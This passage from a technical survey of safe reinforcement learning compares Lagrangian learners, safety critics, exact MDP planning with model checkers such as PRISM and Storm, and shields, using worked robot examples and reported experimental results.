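$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_k-d)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

With a step size of 10, $\lambda$ never exceeds 300, because the robot takes *Long* whenever $\lambda$ is above 290 and a single fall adds at most 9.9. However long the robot runs, it therefore falls at most 30 more times in total than its budget allows.

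A real learner has to learn which route is better at a given $\lambda$ while the penalty is still changing. Theorems for such learners often bound the total excess cost after $K$ episodes by a multiple of $\sqrt K$. A bound of $5\sqrt K$ falls allows 500 excess falls in 10,000 trips and 5,000 in a million. The allowed average excess per trip shrinks from 5% to 0.5%, but the number of extra falls can keep growing. Many of these bounds also let cautious episodes cancel out reckless ones, as the sum above does. Other theorems guarantee only that the policy eventually meets the limit, with no bound on what happens before then. Neither type of result guarantees that the policy meets the limit during training. In the example, the robot is over the limit on every one of its first 2,900 or so trips.

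Meeting the limit doesn't rule out disasters either, as *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out. If the limit on expected cost is 10 per episode, a policy can meet it while incurring a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the others.

The city experiments show how far a real learner can be from its limit. Ascari and colleagues ran a Lagrangian learner on the larger map with a cost limit of zero and four step sizes, three times each:

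| Multiplier step size | Return at the end of training | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

A faster multiplier prevented more violations, but the agent then stopped reaching the goal. The main comparison used the setting with the fewest violations among those that still solved the task, which had a limit of 0.05 and 773 violations.

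Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is a well-known alternative that changes the policy in small steps. At each step it uses recent experience to predict how reward and cost would change near the current policy, then picks the change with the best predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is under the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, observe that these predictions hold only close to the current policy, so their accuracy depends heavily on the step size. The predictions are also estimated from samples. Suppose the robot takes *Short* half the time, which puts its expected cost exactly at the budget of 0.01, and it estimates that cost from 100 trips. There is a 37% chance that it sees no fall, and an update based on that batch would make *Short* even more likely.

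### Blocking actions with a learned risk estimate

Another approach is to learn the risk of each action and block those that look too dangerous. The learned estimate is called a safety critic. In its simplest form it is a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$, the estimated probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as safely as it can. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner updates the entry by

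$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,y-Q(s,a)\,],\qquad y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $Q(s,a)$ is above a threshold, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk instead.

Suppose the robot has a threshold of 0.05 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. If all entries start at 0, nothing stops it from taking *Short* until it falls. The first fall raises the entry for *Short* to 0.1, which is above the threshold, so the robot stops taking that route. The entry then stays at 0.1 forever, although the true risk of 0.02 is below the threshold. If the entries for untried actions start at 1, the robot never falls, but only because it never tries *Short*.

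Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, also note that an agent that wrongly rates a state as dangerous is unlikely to correct the mistake without exploring. Their agent starts from a baseline policy and explores with the riskiest policy it still estimates to be safe. They guarantee safety throughout learning only if there is no approximation error, but estimates from finitely many samples generally have some.

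ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, allows for error in the critic. The agent carries a running budget for expected future cost. Whenever its intended behaviour would exceed the budget according to the critic, a shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the expected cost back within budget. With a correct critic and a budget of 0.01, a robot that wanted to take *Short* every time would end up taking it half the time. If the initial budget $x_0$ is large enough to cover the lowest cost the critic considers achievable, the expected discounted cost satisfies

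$$C \;\le\; x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. This holds in any constrained MDP. A separate result, that the shield still leaves a nearly optimal policy available, covers only deterministic environments, in which every action has a single possible outcome.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on $\Delta$. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, so an agent with a budget of 10 has a guarantee of only 20. Measuring $\Delta$ during training requires knowing the true minimal costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite a classical theorem that $\Delta$ goes to zero for a learner with a finite table and sufficient exploration. But sufficient exploration means trying every action in every state repeatedly, including those that end in a fall.

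ProSh did well in its authors' own tests, which tracked cost during training on six simulated control tasks, with three runs per algorithm. On two running tasks with a speed limit, it stayed under its cost limit of 10 throughout training. On two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it was under the limit after a few steps. Reaching a goal among hazards was harder. One of the five competing algorithms was safer there but earned almost no reward, and the two Lagrangian ones went well over the limit. The paper calls the results on the first four tasks "absolute safety", but this means the average cost stayed under the limit. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 10 allows an average of ten such steps per episode.

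Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), proposed by Ascari and colleagues, estimates the risk of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. Its initial knowledge of the environment comes from hand-written rules that use sensor readings for the four neighbouring cells to give the probability that the next step is safe. The experiments assume that the rules are correct and the sensors free of noise. A critic learns from the one-step probabilities how likely each manoeuvre is to finish safely. POS then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results to sum to one.

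This reweighting steers the agent away from manoeuvres that are nearly certain to fail, but it doesn't enforce a risk budget. If the robot were equally likely to take either route, POS would lower its chance of taking *Short* from 50% to 49.5%. If it always took *Short*, POS wouldn't change that. The theorem behind POS shows only that, if every manoeuvre ends within $N$ steps, the critic's probability estimates are correct after $N$ exact applications of the updating formula. It doesn't limit the number of violations that occur while the estimates are still wrong.

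In practice POS prevented most violations. Over ten runs of 500,000 steps, with the critic learning during training, it had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian learner on the larger map and 80% fewer on the smaller one. On the smaller map the agent was sometimes forced to repeat its previous move, so braking next to a pedestrian could be too late. POS had 75% fewer violations there than a shield that used the same rules but looked only one step ahead. With a critic trained beforehand, POS had close to zero violations on the larger map. The paper does not state whether this count includes violations during the critic's training.

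### What the learner has to know, and when

RECREG is useful for comparing assumptions because it runs the same shield with different amounts of knowledge. It trains one policy for reward and a backup policy to minimize risk. At step $t$ the agent may take an action only if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup policy is below a limit $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The limits add up to at most the total risk budget $\varepsilon$, so a budget of 5% spread evenly over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step.

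The total risk is then at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the step limits, provided that the check is always correct and the backup policy's initial risk is below the budget $\varepsilon$. This sum is at most $2\varepsilon$. Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound of $\varepsilon$ under the same conditions, but that needs a small correction because the backup policy can use up risk before the shield approves any other action. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5%, with limits of 1% for the first step and 3% for the second. The shield rejects the first proposed action, and the backup policy runs a 4% risk on that step and none afterwards. The shield then approves an action with a risk just under 3%, which brings the total to about 6.9%.

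How soon the check becomes correct depends on what the learner knows. If it has the true transition probabilities, the check is correct from the first step of training. If it estimates them from counts, the check is reliable, with high probability, once the learner has tried every action in every state a number of times of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\Big)^{2}|S|\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta},$$

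where $H$ is the number of steps the check looks ahead, $\varepsilon'$ is a margin smaller than $\varepsilon_t$, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a margin of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 900 million tries of each action in each state, leaving out a constant factor. The guarantee doesn't cover the learner while it is making them. If it learns the risks directly, without estimating probabilities, the theorem promises safety only in the limit.

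RECREG also assumes that if an action is too risky, its risk exceeds the allowed level within $H$ steps. This excludes environments where risk builds up more slowly. RECREG reached the required probability of safety in almost all of the small test environments, but the reported figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, after the learner had already made most of its mistakes.

### Images and continuous control

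The strongest argument for these methods is that they run on problems where exact methods can't. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and nobody can write down transition probabilities for every possible image. An agent can still learn from images which situations tend to end badly.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, did this for simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards. Their agent trains a neural network to predict what will happen next, in a compressed form called a latent state. Before acting, it uses this network to simulate many possible futures, and if too many contain a violation, a backup policy takes over. If the learned dynamics are accurate, about 3,000 simulations are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

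That condition is much harder to meet. In every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and true distributions over next states must be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted error and $n$ is the number of steps simulated. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. For an error of 0.05 and 20 steps, the limit is about 0.000003. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and expect it to hold in general only after the agent has explored the whole state space well, although accuracy in the safety-relevant part may be enough.

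Without the guarantee, the method still prevented more than half of the violations on two of three tasks. The table compares it with a Lagrangian learner built on the same kind of predictive network, over five runs of 1 million frames, or 1.5 million on the harder course:

| Task | Violations, latent shield | Violations, Lagrangian | Return, latent shield | Return, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
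| Simple robot, easier course | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car-like robot | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The version in the table combines the shield with a penalty. Without the penalty, the policy trained for reward kept steering towards hazards while the backup policy kept braking. RECREG has a similar version for images. On Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine with limited oxygen, it earned more reward than the comparison methods and kept violations low.

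For engineers who train in simulation, a few thousand violations waste only computing time, and the finished policy is what matters. They can freeze that policy and run a test like the 59 trips on *Short*, whichever method produced it. Few robots would survive 9,354 violations during training on real hardware, even though that is a large improvement on 24,996.

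## Planning with a fully known model

If an engineer knows every transition probability, including the 2% chance that *Short* ends in a fall on the rough ground, a planner can compute the risk of any policy, the lowest risk any policy can achieve, and the policy that earns the most reward within a given risk limit. It can do this before the robot moves, so the robot needs no training period in which it might fall while learning these probabilities.

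### The lowest achievable risk

Let $m_h(s)$ be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For every other state it is 0 when no steps are left, and otherwise

$$m_h(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,m_{h-1}(s').$$

For each action, the planner averages the risks of the possible next states with one fewer step to go, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching that state. It keeps the action with the lowest average.

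The robot with two routes makes only one decision, so here is a slightly larger example. A robot stands on an icy slope. If it chooses *Hold*, it slides off with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is. If it chooses *Climb*, it falls with probability 0.02 and otherwise reaches a ledge. From the ledge it can only cross to a shelter, and it falls on the way with probability 0.01. Once in the shelter, it is safe.

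| Steps left | Risk on the ledge | Slope, *Hold* | Slope, *Climb* | Lowest risk on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0298 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0297 | 0.0298 | 0.0297 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0394 | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0395 | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |

With two steps left, for instance, *Hold* carries a risk of $0.01+0.99\times0.01=0.0199$ and *Climb* a risk of $0.02+0.98\times0.01=0.0298$.

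The safest choice is to hold when three or fewer steps are left, and to climb at once when four or more are left. The safest policy for a fixed number of steps therefore depends on how many are left. A robot that replanned three steps ahead after every action would hold every time and eventually slide off.

The calculation can also prove that no policy meets a requirement, whereas a learner's failure to find a safe policy leaves open whether one exists. For example, a risk budget of 2.5% can be met over two steps but not over four.

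### Why value iteration can stop too early

As $h$ grows, $m_h$ rises towards the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. On the slope, it reaches this limit after four steps and stays at 0.0298. Repeating the recursion until the values settle is called value iteration. In many models the values keep rising without ever reaching their limit, so the planner usually stops once a pass changes no value by more than a small amount, such as one millionth.

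Suppose the robot is stuck on a platform, waiting for a rescue team. At each step it falls with probability one in ten million, the team arrives with probability one in ten million, and otherwise nothing happens. The two endings are equally likely, so the risk of falling is 0.5. The first pass of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001. This change is below the stopping threshold of one millionth, so the planner stops and reports a risk of one in ten million. A stricter rule that compares the change with the current estimate does better, but still stops after about 900,000 passes with an estimate of 0.083.

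Discounting would prevent this by bounding the remaining error. With a discount factor $\gamma$, if the last pass changed no value by more than $d$, the error is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, or $99d$ when $\gamma=0.99$. This bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The probability of ever falling is undiscounted ($\gamma=1$), so the bound doesn't apply to it.

The error also makes accidents look less likely than they are, because value iteration starts from 0 and approaches the true probability from below. The same underestimate is cautious when the probability being computed is that of reaching a goal.

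Widely used software has this problem too. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm, two leading programs for such calculations, on an MDP with five states. The largest probability of reaching the target was 0.75, but both programs returned 0.7248 with a precision setting of one millionth.

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges et al., 2026) presents a harder case built from two chains of states. The agent can move along a chain one state at a time, with a 50% chance of returning to the start on each move, or it can gamble on a jump to the end. With chains of length 20, ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 for the minimum probability of reaching the target, but the correct value is one third. If the target were an accident, an engineer willing to accept an accident probability of at most 30% would wrongly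 conclude that a safe policy exists.

Hartmanns and colleagues designed that example to be difficult, but they also tested 80 models chosen to represent the field's benchmarks. They counted an answer as wrong if its relative error exceeded 0.1%. Ordinary value iteration gave five wrong answers in Storm and seven in mcsta, another such program.

### Bounds from both sides

To certify that a risk is within budget, a planner needs an upper bound on it. Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration runs the recursion twice, starting from 0 and from 1. The true value lies between the two results. The planner can stop when they are close enough, or as soon as both are on the same side of the budget.

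The sequence that starts from 1 can fail to converge to the true risk. If the robot can wait forever in a safe state, the recursion for waiting there only requires the risk to be the same before and after, and any number satisfies that, including 1. The planner therefore first searches the transition graph for states from which the robot can avoid unsafe states forever, and sets their risk to 0. To compute the largest probability of reaching a target, the planner must merge groups of states in which the robot can circulate indefinitely.

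On the platform, interval iteration needs about 101,000 passes to establish that the risk is above 1%, and about 69 million to bring the two bounds within one millionth of each other. Quatmann and Katoen found a way to get tighter bounds from the same kind of calculation. Take a fixed policy, and let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from $s$. Let $q_k(s)$ be the probability that after $k$ steps the outcome is still open, meaning that the agent has reached neither an unsafe state nor a state from which it can no longer reach one. If every open state has some chance of being settled within $k$ steps, then

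$$p_k(s)+q_k(s)\min_t\frac{p_k(t)}{1-q_k(t)}\;\le\;\Pr(\text{ever unsafe})\;\le\;p_k(s)+q_k(s)\max_t\frac{p_k(t)}{1-q_k(t)},$$

where $t$ ranges over the open states. The fraction is the share of settled runs from $t$ that ended badly, and the formula uses its lowest and highest values to bound what will happen in the runs still open. On the platform there is only one open state and the fraction is one half, so both bounds equal 0.5 after a single pass. Most models are less convenient. Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration on their benchmarks.

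An upper bound is especially useful because other people can check it without repeating the calculation. Suppose somebody supplies a policy $\pi$ and a non-negative number $u(s)$ for each state, with $u(s)=1$ for unsafe states and

$$u(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,u(s')$$

for all others. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state under $\pi$ is at most $u(s)$, however the numbers were found. For the slope, take $\pi$ to be *Climb*, with $u=0.0298$ on the slope, 0.01 on the ledge and 0 in the shelter. Anyone can confirm the inequalities by hand.

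Rounding in a computer's arithmetic can also push a bound to the wrong side of the true value. Rounding errors also affect linear programming and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, although both methods are exact in theory. On the two-chain example, Hartmanns and colleagues found that every implementation without exact arithmetic gave wrong answers once the chains were long enough. Computing with exact fractions avoids the problem but takes longer. An exact version of value iteration solved only 25 of the 80 benchmark models within 15 minutes.

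A remedy that takes less computation is to round the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every operation. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, wrote a program that does this and proved it correct with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. Their theorem guarantees that the bounds are valid whenever the program stops. It does not guarantee that the rounded bounds ever come close together, although they did on all 49 test models.

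Such care is warranted. Kohlen and colleagues point to a published algorithm whose description omitted a detail that mattered for only one of 78 benchmark models. Their proof does not cover all of the software, including the code that reads the model and prepares it for the calculation. If that code produces a malformed MDP, the guarantee does not apply.

### The most reward within a risk budget

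So far the planner has only minimised risk. To maximise reward within a budget $\beta$, it can solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. *A Survey on Probabilistic Planning and Temporal Scheduling with Safety Guarantees* (Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet) refers readers to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for the theory.

The unknowns are state-action frequencies. For each state $s$ and action $a$, $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$ before its run ends. Assume that every run eventually ends and that entering an unsafe state ends it. With $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward of one such action, the program is

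$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a)=\mathbf 1[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a'}T(s',a',s)\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for each non-final } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\sum_{s'\in U}T(s,a,s')\;\le\;\beta,\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The equations require the agent to act in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The inequality limits the expected number of entries into unsafe states. Since a run can contain at most one such entry, this number equals the probability of an accident. If the budget covers a fixed number of steps, the planner adds a step counter to the state.

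The planner uses the solution to compute a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. The program does not require this probability to be 0 or 1.

For the robot with two routes and a budget of 1%, there are two unknowns, $x_S$ for *Short* and $x_L$ for *Long*:

$$\text{maximise } 9.8\,x_S+4\,x_L\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_S+x_L=1,\quad 0.02\,x_S\le 0.01,\quad x_S,x_L\ge0 .$$

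Substituting $x_L=1-x_S$ turns the objective into $4+5.8\,x_S$, which is highest when $x_S$ is 0.5, the largest value the budget allows. The robot then takes *Short* half the time and earns an average reward of 6.9. The best deterministic policy within the budget always takes *Long* and earns 4.

The solution also shows how much reward the robot gains from a larger risk budget. Each extra percentage point of budget lets it take *Short* 50 percentage points more often, which adds 2.9 to its reward. That is 290 per unit of probability, the same as the penalty at which the two routes tied. The planner calculates this value by division, without the robot making any trips.

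### Why randomising helps, and who objects

Randomising helps because each deterministic policy has a fixed risk. *Long* carries no risk, while *Short* carries a 2% risk, twice the budget. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it takes *Short* half the time and its overall risk is 1%, which is within the budget.

| Risk budget | Best deterministic reward | Best reward with randomising |
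|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 5.45 |
| 1% | 4 | 6.9 |
| 1.5% | 4 | 8.35 |
| 2% | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Even in a large model, if there is a single risk limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and there only between two actions. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder in general, because the planner must add yes-or-no variables to the linear program, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting mixed-integer program.

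Some people still object to a safety policy that depends on a coin flip, because it doesn't reduce the risk on the trips where the coin comes up *Short*. If the engineers set the limit at 1% because they considered 2% unacceptable, half of the trips are unacceptable. Randomised behaviour is also awkward to test and to investigate after an accident, since the robot may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

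The coin flip makes the most sense for a fleet owner who cares about the total number of accidents. Over a thousand trips with a new robot each time, it leads to an average of ten falls, compared with twenty for *Short*. A rule that no trip may begin with a known risk above 1% is a different requirement. A planner can meet it by deleting *Short* from the model, which lowers expected reward by 2.9 per trip.

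The conflict shrinks when one budget covers several trips. With a 2% budget for two trips, tossing a coin before each earns an expected 13.73, slightly less than the 13.8 from taking *Long* and then *Short*.

Planners can impose other limits in a similar way. In Vermaelen and colleagues' example of an inspection drone, one requirement may cap the chance of a crash, while another may set a minimum chance of completing the inspection. A third may concern the order of events, such as requiring a probability of at least 99% that the drone finishes its environment checks before it starts to land. The survey also notes that an ordinary MDP planner, which only maximises reward, gives no explicit safety guarantee, even with a perfect model.

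### Programs and languages

Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, do these calculations. They take a model and a requirement, list every state the model can reach, and compute the probability or reward in question. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes the usual combination of methods: graph algorithms for probabilities that are exactly 0 or 1, automata for requirements about the order of events, and numerical methods for the rest.

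In PRISM's language, a model consists of variables and rules for changing them. The robot with two routes looks like this, with 0 for the start, 1 for arrival and 2 for a fall:

```
mdp
module robot
  at : [0..2] init 0;
  [short] at=0 -> 0.98:(at'=1) + 0.02:(at'=2);
  [long]  at=0 -> (at'=1);
  [done]  at>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `Pmin=? [ F at=2 ]` returns the smallest probability of ever falling, which is 0. The same query with `Pmax` returns the largest, which is 0.02. Both programs also accept queries that maximise a reward subject to a limit on a probability.

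Researchers in AI planning mostly use other languages. In PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, an engineer describes types of action, such as driving a truck from one place to another, by specifying when each is possible and the probabilities of its effects. One description then covers any number of trucks and places. In RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, the engineer specifies a probability distribution over each variable's next value, given the current state and action. This suits problems where many things change at once, such as traffic at every junction of a city. Both languages are called factored because they describe a state by its features instead of listing each state separately.

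These languages shorten the description, but not necessarily the calculation. A planner may still have to consider every combination of feature values.

### How large a model can be

Current programs routinely handle models with millions of states. Kohlen and colleagues tested their verified program on models of one million to 100 million states, using a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. None of the 49 cases reached the ten-minute time limit, and the program was about as fast as unverified ones. These times cover only interval iteration, not listing the states.

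In theory, linear programming is the best way to solve an MDP, because its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponentially long when there is no discounting. In practice, linear programming is usually the slowest of the three, which is why *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) called the polynomial bound "not particularly comforting". *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that linear programming often falls behind at a few thousand states. In the main comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, the best linear programming solver correctly solved 47 of the 80 benchmark models within the time limit, compared with 74 for ordinary value iteration in Storm.

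The larger difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Researchers call this the state explosion problem.

Vermaelen and colleagues describe their drone by features such as its location, height and battery level. With 10,000 map squares, 20 heights and 101 battery levels, there would be 20.2 million states, which is a manageable number. If the model also had to track the position of one other drone, which could be in any of the 200,000 combinations of square and height, there would be about four trillion states. Storing a single eight-byte number for each would take about 32 terabytes, 250 times the memory of the computer used in the test.

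When the model has a suitable structure, a planner can reduce the computation needed by exploring only the states it is likely to reach or by merging states that behave identically, but neither technique reliably helps. In tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, finding which states to merge took more time than merging them saved on almost every model, and they cite earlier comparisons in which partial exploration sometimes made performance worse.

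According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, checking an MDP against PRISM's full requirement language takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the requirement.

### What the guarantee covers, and who supplies the model

The result is a theorem about the model. In the MDP with transition function $T$, the policy $\pi$, started in $s_0$, reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $\beta$, either within $h$ steps or over an unlimited horizon. This guarantee holds from the first action onward, and it has no confidence level because it needs no samples.

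The theorem applies to a real robot only to the extent that the model's probabilities are correct and the robot can identify its current state. Engineers can also use the same risk calculation to filter the actions of a learner whose rewards are unknown. This use requires a smaller model.

Somebody has to supply that model, with every state, every possible outcome and every probability. With six actions and two outcomes for each, the model for a single drone already has about 240 million probabilities. Instead of entering each probability by hand, an engineer writes a rule, such as "*Lift* raises the drone by one level with probability 0.8", and applies it in every state. This rule assumes that lifting works equally well near a wall, in a gust of wind and with a low battery. If it doesn't, the same mistake appears in millions of probabilities.

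Planning also requires a source for the value 0.8. Vermaelen and colleagues note that engineers usually estimate such probabilities from earlier flights, and that the best policy can be very sensitive to small changes in them. The robot would again have to make risky test trips on *Short* to estimate $p$, unless the estimate came from physics or from records of similar robots.

A new domain needs a new model, and so do many changes to an existing domain. If workers regrade the path or fit the robot with different feet, the 0.02 in the model may no longer be right, and somebody has to measure it again before rerunning the planner.

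## Shields: knowing only the part of the model that matters for safety

A planner needs the whole model, but an engineer who only wants to keep a learning robot out of unsafe states needs to supply just the safety-relevant dynamics, the part of the transition model that determines the chance of reaching an unsafe state. A program uses these dynamics to compute a shield, which filters the robot's actions while the robot learns everything else by trial and error. For the robot with two routes, the engineer must know the chance of a fall on each route, but not the rewards.

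Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning from research on controllers that react to their surroundings. They note that an agent needs outside knowledge to avoid bad states throughout exploration, which is consistent with the argument about the first action. Their shield should also interfere as little as possible, blocking only actions that could endanger safety.

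Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before each decision. The learning algorithm must accept such a list, and several popular ones have versions that do. A post-shield replaces a disallowed action after the learner has proposed it. It works with any algorithm, but the programmer must credit the reward to the action the robot took. Otherwise, if the robot proposes *Short* and the shield sends it along *Long*, the robot will learn that *Short* gives a reward of 4. With either design, the environment and the shield together form an MDP as long as the shield doesn't change, so algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge.

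### What the safety model can leave out

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. The dots determine the score but do not affect the ghosts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) reduced the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$ by ignoring the dots. Each dot doubles the number of states because it is either present or eaten, so 126 dots are enough to account for this difference, a factor of about $10^{38}$.

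*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives an exact condition for leaving out part of the model. An engineer may merge two states if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each merged state. If each state is a list of features, the engineer can choose which ones to keep by starting with those that directly affect the cost, adding every feature that influences them, and repeating until there are no more to add. For a robot arm that can overheat, the model might need a record of how often the motor has run in the last hour, but not the position of the object the arm is reaching for.

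How much this saves depends on the environment. In one of Simão and colleagues' test problems, an agent on a small grid was penalized for walking near a cliff. The penalty depended on both of the agent's coordinates, so the "abstract" model had to be the complete model of how the agent moves. Similarly, if a drone falls when its battery is empty, the safety model must include everything that drains the battery.

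### A game against the environment

For an absolute guarantee, the engineer treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any possible outcome of an action. The calculation starts by marking the unsafe states $U$. It then marks every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that is already marked, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing:

$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{s:\ \text{for every } a \text{ there is } s'\in D_i \text{ with } T(s,a,s')>0\}.$$

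The states left unmarked at the end are called the winning region. In each of them, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region. There is always at least one such action, since the calculation would otherwise have marked the state.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone flying past a building in a wind that may push it sideways. In a cell next to the wall, the wind can blow the drone into the building whether it heads north or east, so the calculation marks that cell as dangerous. One cell further out, either move may end in a marked cell, so that cell is marked too. Further passes mark the cells from which the wind can force a crash within three steps.

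The formula uses $T$ only to check whether a probability is above zero, so the engineer needs the transition graph but not the probabilities. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The formula is useful when there is too little data to estimate probabilities, or when the other party really is an opponent.

The resulting shield has two properties that probabilistic shields lack. It is safe with any learner, because no sequence of allowed actions leaves the winning region. It also never interferes with a perfectly safe policy, because every blocked action has some chance of leading to a marked state, from which every policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state.

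In a test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. They assumed the second drone was trying to collide with the first. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never collided and reached its final performance in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner needed. The unshielded learner eventually earned about as much reward, but it learned to avoid collisions only after having many of them.

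An absolute shield can also make a task impossible. The robot on the icy slope can hold on or climb to the ledge, and from the ledge it can only cross to the shelter. Each of these actions carries a small risk of a fall, so only the shelter is in the winning region. The shield therefore blocks both actions at the start, even though climbing at once leads to the shelter 97% of the time. It would block them even if each risk were one in a billion.

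In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a 15-cell grid with slippery ground and a pit. An agent trained only for reward had a 12.5% risk of an accident. An absolute shield reduced the risk to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's actions.

### Checking the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small enough risk. It uses the lowest achievable risk $m_h(s)$ that a planner computes with the recursion described earlier. If $h$ steps remain, the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ when

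$$\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,m_{h-1}(s')\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the risk of taking $a$ now and then behaving as safely as possible. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest risk or a fixed emergency action, such as braking.

Könighofer and colleagues use a chain of four steps to show what can go wrong. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. If there is no accident, the agent moves on to the next step. The probability of an accident over the whole chain must not exceed 10%, so a safe agent that never randomises can choose B at most once.

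Suppose the agent proposes B at the first step. If it takes only A afterwards, its total risk is exactly 10%, so the shield allows B. At the second step, an agent that has survived is in the same position as before. Taking B now and A afterwards again carries a risk of 10%, and the shield allows it again. The same happens at the third and fourth steps. An agent that takes B every time therefore has a total risk of

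$$1-0.9^4\approx 34\%.$$

Each check assumes that the agent will be careful from the next step onwards, but nothing forces it to be. The total risk can therefore grow with the length of the mission. Suppose every check covers the rest of the same $n$-step mission, and the agent takes the safest action whenever no action passes. The total risk is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and it can reach this bound in the chain. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 20 steps, the bound is 64%.

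Könighofer and colleagues consider a shield that allows B only if the agent hasn't taken it before. This shield meets the budget, but they object that it blocks actions because of past risks that did no harm, and that it tends to be conservative and hard to compute. They also consider a shield that never allows B, but in other environments such a rule may leave the agent with no allowed action even though safe policies exist. They settle on the check at each step and accept that the total risk may exceed the budget.

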